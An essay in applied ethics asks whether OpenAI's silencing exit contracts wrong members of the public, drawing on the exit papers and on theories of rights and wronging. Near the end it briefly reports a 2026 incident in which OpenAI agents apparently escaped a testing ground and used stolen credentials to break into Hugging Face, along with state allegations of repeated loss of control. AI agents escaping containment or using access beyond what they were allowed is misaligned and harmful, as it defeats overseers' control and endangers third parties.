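# Do contracts that silence AI employees wrong the public they might have warned?

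## What did OpenAI ask departing employees to sign?

In a contract of silence, someone promises not to say certain things in return for something. Companies often ask departing employees to sign one, and the usual complaint about the harsher ones is that they mistreat the employee. The question here is whether they can also wrong the members of the public whom the employee might have warned of a danger, and who had no say in the contract.

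The test case is OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI says it exists to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans) benefits everyone. Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) quotes a recruitment page on which the company wrote that still more powerful systems could even lead to human extinction. People who work there are well placed to notice if something is going wrong. In May 2024 Piper, a reporter for the news site Vox, revealed that departing employees who wanted to keep shares they had already earned had to sign an agreement that included a promise, with no end date, not to criticise the company.

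### Pay that comes as shares

OpenAI, like many start-ups, pays its staff largely in equity, a share in the ownership of the company. Employees earn it gradually, and it "vests" when it becomes theirs. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets the rules for the holding company behind these shares, or "units". By default, a quarter vests after one year and the rest in equal monthly portions over the next three years. According to Vox, tech workers think of vested equity roughly as they think of last year's salary. They find a clawback, in which the company takes back or cancels equity they have already earned, no more acceptable than a demand to return old pay cheques.

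Employers commonly ask departing employees to sign a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. In exchange, they offer severance, which is money or benefits beyond what the employee has already earned. Lawyers call what each side gives "consideration", and a promise given without any in return is usually not a binding contract. OpenAI asked for the release but offered no new money in exchange.

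### The exit papers

Vox published three versions of the papers. One set from 2024, with the employee's name blacked out, begins with a letter confirming the resignation, bearing the names of Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, the general counsel (OpenAI, 2024). The letter required anyone who wanted to keep their vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days. The release is a separate contract of 25 paragraphs. It has a signature line for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Vox reported that he signed it.

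Under Paragraph 1, an employee who signs "will retain" the units that had already vested, and receives no severance or other benefit. Piper later wrote that this provision was the first thing that made her stop, because she knew many people in the industry would see it as crossing a nearly sacred line.

In return, the employee agrees in paragraph 6 to release OpenAI and its officers, directors and investors from every claim, known or unknown, that arose before signing. These claims range from unpaid wages and discrimination to "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)". Someone who releases a whistleblowing claim gives up the chance to sue over past retaliation, but the release does not itself forbid whistleblowing. The restrictions on speech are in three other paragraphs.

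Paragraph 12 is a non-disclosure clause, a promise not to reveal specified information. It covers an extremely broad range of information, including policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies" as well as trade secrets and computer programs. The employee may disclose none of it without written consent from the chief operating officer. The clause probably changed less than it seems to, because employees had already signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined, and that agreement stayed in force whatever they did on leaving.

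The bigger change was a non-disparagement clause in paragraph 14, a promise not to criticise someone even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. Suppose a former employee reads OpenAI's published safety reports and tells a newspaper that the company is being reckless. She has kept her non-disclosure promise, because she revealed nothing confidential, but has very likely broken the non-disparagement one. Describing an unreleased model admiringly would break only the non-disclosure promise.

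OpenAI's version covers "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about the company or any of the people and firms that the employee has released from claims. The statement must be made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a departing employee with a good lawyer might argue that she meant to protect the public, not to harm anyone's reputation. Relying on that argument could put her savings at risk, since a warning that a company is careless with a dangerous technology does hurt its reputation if anybody believes it. The clause makes no exception for true statements. It also has no end date, which is why Piper could describe it as binding people for the rest of their lives.

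In paragraph 10 the employee also promises to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". The employee may tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant, a spouse or partner, parents and children, but is liable if any of them talks. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. The wording in this version covers the agreement's terms and does not mention its existence. In practice the difference is small, since a person who says she can't comment because she promised not to criticise OpenAI has disclosed a term.

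Paragraph 10 may matter more to outsiders than to the employee, because it makes it hard for them to find out whether a former employee who says nothing has no complaints or has promised not to voice them. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, quit in the week of Piper's report, Leike at first announced only that he had resigned. A few days later he said he was worried that the company had moved away from a safety-focused culture.

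If a former employee breaks any of these promises, paragraph 11 allows OpenAI to seek damages and a court order to stop the speech. If OpenAI proves a breach, it can also recover its legal fees and whatever it paid under the agreement, expressly including equity. A departing employee could therefore lose their units either by refusing to sign or by signing and later speaking out. Disputes would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, who would normally order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees.

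The papers make some exceptions, which accounts of the affair often omit. The employee may file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations, though she may not collect any money as a result. She may obey a court order if she promptly tells the company's human resources department about it. She keeps rights that the law doesn't allow her to waive, such as the right of workers to act together over their conditions, and she may talk about sexual harassment. The exceptions don't mention legislators. A former employee who had seen something alarming could therefore have taken it to a regulator without breaking this contract, but could not safely have taken it to a journalist, to researchers elsewhere, or to the public.

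The signing deadline also seems inconsistent with the letter. Employees had 60 days to sign a release, but paragraph 24 made this release void unless they signed it within seven days. When people asked for longer, OpenAI's representatives pushed back in emails that Vox saw.

### Where the power over equity came from

OpenAI cited the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, when it threatened to cancel units that departing employees already owned. Under section 7.5(c), a departing holder who does not deliver "a general release of claims" within 60 days has every unit "cancelled and reduced to zero", and must also return any payouts that the cancelled units should not have earned. The section doesn't mention criticism, so a new employee who read it closely would have expected to sign an ordinary waiver of lawsuits on leaving. But it also requires the release to be "in form and substance acceptable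 to the Company", and the one OpenAI used included a gag clause.

The same agreement gave the company other ways to get at a person's equity:

- **Cancellation.** Under section 7.5(d) the company can cancel units "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company" when it has removed the holder on certain grounds. Vox described this as a power over anyone whom the company terminates. The wording is somewhat narrower, but one of the grounds is the company's good-faith finding that keeping the holder would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and it isn't hard to imagine a company making that finding about a prominent critic. Whether it could do so to someone who had already resigned is less clear, since the exit letter treats a leaver as having withdrawn already.
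- **Forced sale.** Under section 7.8(g) it can buy out a former employee at any time for the fair market value of the units. The person gets paid, and misses whatever growth comes later.
- **Exclusion from sales.** OpenAI is a private company, so nobody can sell its shares on a stock exchange. Holders wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges, and under section 7.9 the company's manager decides who may take part.

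OpenAI threatened at least once to exclude a former employee from future share sales. Vox reported that after he refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company stopped talking about cancelling his units. Instead, new papers warned that he would not be eligible for future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own shares in a company worth about $80 billion, but would have no way to sell them. When Vox asked about this tactic, an OpenAI spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

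All three signatures on the signature page of the Aestas agreement are those of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He signed once for the company that manages the holding company and twice on behalf of its members. The cover page has a notice that the duty to develop safe artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all humanity takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

### The refusal, and the week in May

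Most of the departing employees Vox learned about gave in and signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance, did not sign. He quit in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence. TIME valued the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote that it was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

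He wrote online that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say. He pointed out that the confidentiality promise he had made on joining still bound him, but he refused to take on any further obligation. He therefore risked most of his family's wealth to keep open the possibility of a warning, before he had a particular warning to give. According to Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he confirmed in May 2024 that he still had the vested equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

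Piper's first report came out on Friday 17 May. After publication, OpenAI sent her a statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman posted a reply the next day. He repeated that the company had never clawed anything back, and added that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called it embarrassing, and took the blame. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". On 22 May Vox published its second report, which included the exit letter, the release and the pages of the Aestas agreement with Altman's signatures.

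A letter bearing Kwon's name stated the threat plainly. Kwon told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier, so somebody in the company knew of the problem before Vox reported it. OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's equity seems to have held up. Vox did not produce a case, and Kokotajlo's is some evidence for the claim. But this is a weaker defense of the company than Altman's post implied, because a threat can keep people silent without being carried out.

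What Altman knew is still in dispute. His signature on the Aestas agreement shows that he approved a contract under which departing employees could lose their units for not signing a release. It doesn't show that he had read page 51, and even if he had, he would not have learned about the non-disparagement clause from section 7.5(c). When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the agreement without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

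Later evidence has made Altman's account harder to accept without settling the matter. In April 2025 a group of former employees filed a brief in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, the researcher Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in these practices. Markov's time on the staff gives his claim some weight, but he now works for Anthropic, a competitor, which may bias him. When Musk's case came to trial in May 2026, Altman had to answer claims that he was a prolific liar, as Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) recounted. Those claims bear on how far to trust his word in general, and only indirectly on what he knew about a particular clause in 2023.

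What the chief executive knew matters a good deal for how much to blame him personally, but it matters less for anyone a former employee might have warned, because the promise kept people just as quiet whether or not he had read it.

### Whom the release left out

In a 23 May memo that CNBC saw, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from the ones they had signed. According to CNBC's report as Slashdot carried it, the company promised not to enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they had agreed to.

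The release excluded anyone whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI did not say who the others were. This is a guess, but they may well have included senior people, who tend to know the most, because a departing employee usually needs some bargaining power to get such a promise from the company.

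The non-disclosure duties also remained. Former staff could now call OpenAI reckless, but they still could not reveal the confidential facts that had led them to think so. Piper called the release a huge step forward, but noted that the company had not yet promised never to exclude critics from tender offers.

Some outsiders doubted that the message had reached everyone. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon afterwards, estimated that the clause had silenced hundreds of people and noted that few had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret demand for its clients' data. If the notice disappears, readers can infer that the company has received one. The idea of applying this device to former employees suggests that outsiders could learn little by listening to them.

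There are two complaints here. The first is the employee's. OpenAI threatened to cancel pay she had already earned unless she agreed to stay silent. The second, if it holds up, belongs to people who had no part in OpenAI's contracts. Someone who might have told them about a danger agreed not to, they received nothing in return, and paragraph 10 was supposed to keep them from finding out.

A company could answer the first complaint without addressing the second. Suppose OpenAI had offered each departing employee several million dollars in new money, a year to decide and a lawyer of her own choosing. It would be hard to say that OpenAI had mistreated her, but she would be just as silent, and more of her colleagues would probably have signed.

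## How can a contract wrong people who never signed it?

If OpenAI had paid its departing staff millions and found them lawyers, critics would have had to base any remaining objection to the contracts on their effect on other people. A critic could argue that a contract harms the public, that it is wrong to make, or that it wrongs members of the public, meaning that they have a complaint of their own.

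Suppose a baker pays a departing assistant to keep quiet. If she promises not to reveal his rye bread recipe, the town is slightly worse off, because rival bakers would have copied the loaf and sold it for less, but hardly anyone would think the contract wrong. If she promises not to tell the tax office about his second set of books, the contract is wrong, but it's hard to name a particular person who is owed an apology. If she promises not to reveal that his "nut-free" cake contains almonds, a customer with an allergy who eats it can complain that the baker wronged her.

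The legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, also uses tax evasion as an example of acting wrongly without wronging anybody in particular. Other people may be indignant about it, but personal resentment would be out of place, and so would a demand for an apology or compensation. Those responses belong to a person whom somebody has wronged. (Strictly speaking, the baker wrongs the customer, and perhaps the assistant does too. A contract that wrongs people is shorthand for people who wrong others by making it or by holding someone to it.)

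### Does every wrong violate a right?

Most philosophers who write about wronging hold that you wrong someone when you violate her claim-right, a right that consists in your owing her a duty. If you borrow ten pounds from Ann and never repay it, you wrong Ann, because you owed her the money, but you don't wrong her brother, however strongly he disapproves. Crescente Molina (2026), in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell*, lists some of the people to whom Cornell attributes this view, including the judges Blackstone, Holmes and Cardozo and the contemporary philosophers Stephen Darwall, Arthur Ripstein and R. Jay Wallace.

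Julian Jonker (2023), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, splits the view into two claims. The first is that Ann has a right that you do something exactly when you owe her a duty to do it. The second is that she has this right exactly when you would wrong her by inappropriately failing to do it. Jonker includes "inappropriately" because people sometimes have good reason to go against a right. For example, someone caught in a snowstorm may break into a stranger's cabin and burn the furniture to stay alive. That person owes the owner for the furniture but has probably not wronged her. A company might offer a similar defence for keeping a dangerous recipe secret, even from people who would otherwise have a right to know about it.

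The best-known legal statement of the standard view is Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), which Jed Lewinsohn's *‘I Didn’t Know It Was You’* examines closely. A railway guard pushed a passenger onto a moving train and knocked loose a package that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing well down the platform. Cardozo ruled against her because she had to show "the violation of her own right", and the guard could not have foreseen any danger to someone standing where she was.

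The allergic customer can easily meet this test, since the baker sold her the cake and lied about it. A person who has never dealt with OpenAI has more to prove. She needs a right to hear about certain dangers, or at least a right that companies not obstruct people who would tell her about them, and both are disputable. She can't simply assert a right not to suffer this kind of wrong. As Cornell points out, anyone can attach the word "right" to any wrong, and the label explains nothing unless the right adds something beyond the wrong itself.

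Cornell himself thinks she may not need one. In *Wrongs, Rights, and Third Parties* (2015) and the book *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart* (2025), he argues that we can wrong people without violating their rights. In one of his cases, you overhear a colleague telling a customer that the South Bridge has reopened after repairs. Later that day you have an asthma attack, rush for the hospital by way of the bridge, and find it closed. The next day your colleague explains that he lied as a prank on the customer, whom he dislikes.

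Your colleague surely owes you an apology. But he didn't lie to you, and if he violated anyone's right to the truth, it was the customer's. If you had a right of your own not to be harmed by a lie told to somebody else, so did everyone who might have walked past, and Cornell finds it unnatural to multiply rights this way. Jonker traces the discomfort to what we expect rights to do. We expect a right to give its holder a say over what someone else does, but if everyone within earshot has one, some of them may enjoy the prank and want it to go ahead. We also expect a right to guide the person who owes the duty, and your colleague could hardly have consulted everyone who might overhear him.

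In a December 2025 review of the book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, Sandy Steel lists the features by which Cornell recognises a right. The holder of a right can waive the other person's duty, demand that they perform it, and enforce it. The duty also has special weight in deciding what to do, and rights have a distinctive feel. Before your asthma attack, you were in no position to demand or waive anything concerning the bridge, because nobody knew you would need it. Cornell concludes that rights and wrongs have different functions. According to the book's abstract on PhilPeople, rights determine how we ought to treat each other, while only wrongs determine what corrective action is appropriate afterwards.

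In a 2017 Jotwell review of the 2015 paper, Scott Hershovitz picks out a real case that is closer to bought silence. A physical therapist in Maine hypnotised a man's daughter to treat her jaw pain. The father alleged that the hypnosis implanted false memories, which led her to accuse him falsely of sexual abuse. He sued the therapist for negligence, and the court dismissed the case because a therapist owes duties about treatment only to the patient. Cornell agrees that the therapist owed the father no duty in choosing the treatment, but thinks the therapist still wronged him because the treatment was wrongful and injured him. In Cornell's view, that injury is enough to give the father standing to complain.

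OpenAI's exit terms could fit this pattern. The company threatened to take away pay that an employee had earned. If this threat wronged anyone, it wronged her. Suppose she kept quiet as a result, and a stranger suffered an injury that her warning would have prevented. On Cornell's account, the stranger could have a complaint against OpenAI even if he never had a right to hear from her.

The stranger's complaint would then depend on the employee's, and an employee with a generous contract has none. Cornell's later *Competition Wrongs* suggests a way round this. He argues that a person can have a private grievance when someone harms her by breaking a norm that protects the public at large. In one of his examples, Leroy Azar, a former employee of the Florida property company Lehigh, followed its customers in the street and persuaded them to cancel their contracts and buy from him. A court held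 that Azar had wronged Lehigh, even though federal law let the customers cancel within three days and Lehigh therefore had no legal right to keep them.

Buying an employee's silence seems similar. She is free to say nothing, just as the customers were free to cancel, but it doesn't follow that an outsider may use any means he likes to bring that about. Unlike Lehigh, however, which had contracts with its customers, the public has no contract with the employee. Anyone who makes this argument also has to identify which public norm a company breaks when it offers a willing employee a good price for her silence.

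### "Whoever" as the holder of a right

Jonker thinks Cornell gives up on rights too early. In the bridge case, he argues, the right belongs to whoever might foreseeably rely on the lie, and you turned out to be that person, so we don't need to give a right to everyone within earshot. He treats another of Cornell's cases the same way. A con man steals the prize money before a charity lottery, and your name is then drawn. Jonker argues that no particular entrant had a right to the money when it was stolen, but whoever was going to win did.

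We do think like this about ordinary duties, even though it sounds like a trick of grammar. Someone who sets a trap on a footpath has a duty not to injure whoever comes along, even before anyone has decided to go for a walk. Jonker also thinks that his account, unlike Cornell's, explains why the liar wronged you in particular and did not merely do something wrong that happened to hurt you.

With contracts that silence employees, the right would belong to anyone foreseeably harmed because they were not warned. That would answer the worry that the public is too large and vague to have rights. But a defender of the standard view would still have to show what the right entitles those people to.

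Lewinsohn's argument against other theories is also a problem for this one. Many philosophers think that rights exist to protect their holders' interests. Your interest is in not being hurt, however anyone describes you. When your colleague lied, you and the woman at the next desk may have been equally likely to need the bridge. If you both had the same interests and faced the same risk, those interests can't explain why you had a right and she did not. Lewinsohn compares this to a lottery, where winning doesn't show that your chances were good to begin with. Jonker leaves open whether his "whoever" rights fit a theory based on interests, and if they don't, it is unclear what they rest on.

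Another weakness of Cornell's account is that it may set no limit on who can complain of being wronged. Hershovitz imagines that the therapist never hypnotises anyone, but carelessly tells the daughter that the previous patient was abused by her father. The remark breaches that patient's confidentiality and leads the daughter to falsely accuse her own father. He is driving to meet his defence lawyer when a child runs out in front of his car. Hershovitz doesn't believe that the breach of confidentiality wronged the child, and it is hard to disagree. Someone who was never warned of a danger can distinguish her case from the child's. The remark led to the accident by pure chance, whereas a company that pays for silence about a danger is paying to keep people from hearing of it. The unwarned person would still have to show that the employee would otherwise have spoken and that somebody would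 have listened.

Steel thinks it is less clear that you would have a grievance if your colleague had been careless about the bridge instead of lying. He suggests that perhaps everyone has a right not to suffer serious distress as a result of a lie, whether or not the liar could foresee it. This difference matters for contracts of silence. A firm that pays to conceal a hazard it knows about resembles the liar, while one that copies a non-disparagement clause from a template without thinking about safety is closer to the careless colleague, and the public's complaint against it is probably weaker. So what OpenAI's managers knew may affect the public's complaint after all.

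### What the employee can sign away

An employee's agreement can't release a company from a duty it owes to the public, because only the person to whom you owe a duty can release you from it. If you owe ten pounds each to Ann and Ben, Ann can forgive your debt to her but not your debt to Ben. Similarly, an employee who signs freely, with good advice and for good money, may give up any complaint about her own treatment. But if OpenAI owes the public a duty not to pay employees to withhold warnings, she can't release the company from it, however much it pays her. Nor can she release herself from any duty she may have to tell others that they are in danger.

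The employee's consent still makes some difference. Where the public's complaint depends on a wrong done to her, as in the case of the threatened equity, her free consent removes both the wrong and the complaint. Any remaining complaint must rest on the public's own rights or on a public norm. The customer with the nut allergy has such a complaint, and it stands even if the baker paid his assistant well.

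The people at risk have not waived anything themselves. Nobody asked them to, and under a clause like OpenAI's paragraph 10, which kept the agreement's terms secret, they could hardly have known there was anything to waive.

### A crowd of strangers and a small risk

Unlike the allergic customer, who is one person in hospital, the people an AI researcher might have warned are many strangers, each of whom runs a small risk of a harm that may never happen. It is fair to ask which of them the company has wronged.

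The fact that the people who never signed are strangers to those who did matters least. Lewinsohn imagines someone who does something today that endangers whoever is in a certain building at noon tomorrow. This person has every reason to think that Hector will be there and that a dear friend, Bertha, will be across town. But Bertha is in the building and Hector isn't. If she gets hurt, "I didn't know it was you" is no excuse. Hector has no complaint, although he seemed to be the one in danger.

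Lewinsohn calls the rule behind these verdicts "Danger Zone". If someone ought to realise that an act creates an unreasonable risk of harming people with a certain property, such as standing in a particular place or drinking from a particular well, he has a duty not to do it. He owes that duty to everyone who turns out to have the property, and only to them, even if he has never heard of them.

The size of the risk causes more difficulty. In another of Lewinsohn's cases, a man spills liquid on the smooth marble stairs of Grand Central Station and doesn't mop it up, because he has to catch an early train to save his marriage. So many people use the stairs that someone is quite likely to get badly hurt, though the risk to any given commuter is tiny. If a woman slips and breaks her hip, we would expect him to apologise and her to resent what he did. Pointing out that her own chance of falling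 had been very low would be a poor defence.

If ten million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury, the expected number of victims is ten. If the risks are independent, the chance that no one is injured is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

Some philosophers resist adding up risks in this way. Wallace holds that a person's objection to an act depends only on what the act can be expected to do to her. On that view, each commuter's objection is weak, and a marriage easily outweighs it. According to Lewinsohn, the main support for this approach is Johann Frick's example, in which a mass vaccination seems permissible although the children who carry a certain gene will die. Nobody knows which children carry it, and the programme is a good bet for each child considered separately.

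A company could defend ordinary trade secrets this way, by arguing that everyone can expect to gain from the inventions that secrecy encourages. It would be much harder to show that each member of the public can expect to gain from not hearing about a danger to herself. Lewinsohn also seems right to object that Wallace's view leaves the woman on the stairs without a complaint, which is hard to believe.

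Unlike the danger of a wet staircase, the risk of human extinction that OpenAI's recruitment page mentioned isn't divided among the people exposed to it. If the chance of extinction is one per cent, each person alive at the time has a one per cent chance of dying from it. But one employee's silence may well make only a tiny difference to that figure.

### Can a risk wrong someone if nothing happens?

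Now suppose the woman walks down the wet stairs without slipping. Lewinsohn follows the tradition in negligence law of treating breach of duty and the resulting harm as separate. Under Danger Zone, the man violated a duty he owed her as soon as she was among the people in danger, even though a court would award damages only for an injury.

Cornell's account is less help to someone who is never injured. If an outsider needs an injury to have standing to complain of someone else's wrongful act, she seems to have no standing. This leaves anyone defending the public's complaint with an awkward tradeoff. The standard view requires them to show that the public has a right, but lets the public complain of its violation before anyone is hurt. Cornell's account doesn't require such a right, but the public may have to wait until a disaster injures someone before it can complain.

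*Rights, Wronging, and Equality of Status* defends a different view, that we wrong others when we fail to give them adequate concern as moral equals. On this view, setting back people's interests is neither necessary nor sufficient for wronging them. This fits some cases well. Lewinsohn grants that if someone tries without justification to hurt you and misses, you have a proper grievance against him. Similarly, a firm that knows its product is poisoning a town and pays a chemist to keep quiet seems to wrong the townspeople even if, by luck, the poison does them no harm.

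But if a failure of concern is what wrongs people, it is hard to avoid counting too many people as wronged. Lewinsohn describes a burglar who picks one house in a row of identical houses because its lights are off. He has shown as much contempt for the neighbours' property rights as for the owner's, yet we don't think of the neighbours as his victims. Judge Andrews, dissenting in *Palsgraf*, was willing to say that a careless act wrongs "all who might have been there". Lewinsohn thinks this departs too far from how we actually identify victims.

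Lewinsohn ends up favouring the view that social and legal practices settle who counts as a victim, and that we should judge those practices, like practices of punishment, by whether they are fair and do enough good. If he is right, whether the public has a complaint about a contract of silence depends partly on whether we have a practice of recognising such complaints, or good reason to start one, so we can't settle the question by thinking about the contract alone. He also thinks it is unfair to blame people under a practice they had no chance to know about, which would count against judging an old contract by a new practice.

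Requiring people to wait for an injury before they can complain seems too strict. If a woman learns that the owner of her well paid someone not to say it was contaminated, she is entitled to be angry with him before she falls ill. She can demand that he release the person he paid and tell her what is in the water. She can claim compensation for illness only if she becomes ill.

Many contracts of silence are signed before anyone knows whether there will be anything to warn about. Daniel Kokotajlo had no particular warning in mind when he refused OpenAI's terms. If no danger ever arises, the company has only weakened a safeguard that turned out not to be needed, but doing so can still be unreasonable. Lewinsohn says that any account of unreasonable risk has to consider how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how burdensome it would be to avoid the risk. The public's complaint in such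 a case is weak, but the company could address it by adding a sentence that exempts safety warnings from its non-disparagement clause.

Someone who claims that a contract of silence wrongs the public therefore has to show that:

- making or enforcing the contract was wrong, and not merely costly to outsiders
- it violated a right held by the people at risk, or else injured them through a wrong to the employee or a breach of a public norm
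- the contract itself made a warning less likely, and the employee would not have kept quiet anyway
- the complaint belongs to those exposed to the danger, whoever they are, and not to everyone who disapproves
- if nobody has yet come to harm, the risk was unreasonable and there is something that the company already owes them

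## Does the public have a claim to what insiders know about AI risks?

Someone whose well is contaminated seems to have a right to be told. The philosopher Lani Watson calls such rights "epistemic rights", and in *The Right to Know* (2021) she describes them as rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. One of her examples is a patient's right to know the results of her medical test. The patient has no right to know another patient's results, however useful she would find them. Anyone who thinks the public has a claim to what AI researchers know therefore has to explain why that information is more like the patient's own results than like another patient's.

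The patient may also have more than one right. Her doctor must tell her the result. If he doesn't and a nurse is about to, he must not pay the nurse to keep quiet. Similarly, the public could have a strong claim, that OpenAI must tell people what it knows about the dangers of its systems, or a weaker one, that OpenAI must not stop a willing person from telling them.

### Self-protection and consent

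People usually need to know about a danger in order to avoid it. The woman can stop drinking from the well, but it's less obvious what she could do if she learned that a model at OpenAI had behaved alarmingly in a test. For most people, self-protection is a rather poor reason for wanting to know about the risks of advanced AI, but it is a much better one for people who run computer systems that an AI might attack. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A victim that knows about such an attack can change its passwords and look for damage.

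Consent gives a different reason. Doctors may not normally operate on a patient without her informed consent, and some philosophers have thought that companies need something similar from the people they put at risk. Sven Ove Hansson explains in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) why the idea doesn't transfer well. A patient can refuse an operation, but if everyone exposed to a risk could refuse it, nobody could build a chemical plant or a motorway. Often nobody can even say exactly who is exposed. With advanced AI, one refusal anywhere in the world would be enough to stop the work. (Some people would welcome that, but they would have to accept the same veto over everything else.)

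Hansson proposes in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that each of us has a right not to have others expose us to risk, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to our advantage. For example, you accept the risk from other people's driving because they accept the risk from yours. If he is right, a company doesn't need everyone's permission to develop AI. But the arrangement has to benefit the people exposed, and they can't judge whether it does while the company hides how large the risk is.

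### Information for voters

Citizens also need information to govern. Alexander Meiklejohn, in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948), compared a democracy to a town meeting. The chairman may cut off someone who wanders from the point, but nobody may keep a relevant argument from the voters because it is unwelcome. Meiklejohn cared more that voters hear whatever bears on their decision than that everyone gets to talk.

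He was writing about what governments may suppress, and OpenAI isn't a government. Voters also make decisions about banking without a right to read a bank's internal memos. They elect legislators, who can order banks to hand over what regulators need. So voters' need for information seems to support a public power to compel disclosure, but it doesn't settle how much a company owes anyone before a legislature acts.

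The United States Congress did act on hazardous chemicals, passing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the next summer a leak at the company's plant in West Virginia had sent over a hundred to hospital. The Act requires businesses that hold hazardous chemicals above set amounts to report them to emergency planners and the local fire department, and to report certain accidental releases immediately. Many factories must also file yearly estimates of what they release into the air, water and land, which the government publishes as the Toxics Release Inventory.

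The inventory doesn't limit how much anyone may release, but publication alone had some effect. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that when the first figures came out in 1989, the publicly traded companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, so investors, at least, seem to have learned something from the figures.

People living beside a chemical plant had no general legal right to these reports before Congress created one, though they may have had a moral right to them. But the Act is better evidence of what legislators thought fair and workable than of what every company owes the public without a law.

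Chemicals are also easier to report than most AI risks, because a factory can weigh its chlorine, while much of what an AI researcher might warn about is an argument. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, defines a "risk-related concern" in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future. Any large AI company must contain many such arguments, some of them silly, and a duty to publish them all would be unworkable. The weaker claim avoids this problem, because an employee who finds one of these arguments convincing can decide to make it public, and outsiders can then judge it for themselves.

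### Whoever creates the danger

Someone who drops a crate of glass on a road has to clear it up or warn drivers, even if he dropped it by accident. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, includes the general rule that a person who realises, or should realise, that he has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. This rule seems to be common sense as well as law, and it is probably the best ground for the strong claim, because it explains why OpenAI in particular would owe a warning and to whom.

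The rule applies only where somebody has created an unreasonable risk, and people who think the risks of AI are small will deny that OpenAI has. Two American states have sued the company, arguing that it has. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and concealing serious risks of ChatGPT, according to David Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. California sued in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight, admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times in testing, and refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents.

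These are allegations. Responding to California's suit, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He also said that every major AI lab had found the same problem and that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out.

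Both states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people, which is easier to condemn than keeping quiet. A company that assures the public that its tests are under strict control gives people a reason to take fewer precautions. If the assurance turns out to be false, the company seems to owe them a correction, even if it had no duty to say anything before.

### When confidentiality gives way to danger

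The best-known case on secrets and danger began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. According to her parents' later lawsuit, he didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

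In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them. American law doesn't usually hold people responsible for what others do, but the court thought the relationship between therapist and patient was close enough to create a duty to the victim. It accepted that therapy depends on confidentiality but held that safety came first. Justice Mathew Tobriner wrote, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Justice William Clark, dissenting, predicted that the ruling would cause more violence, because patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts.

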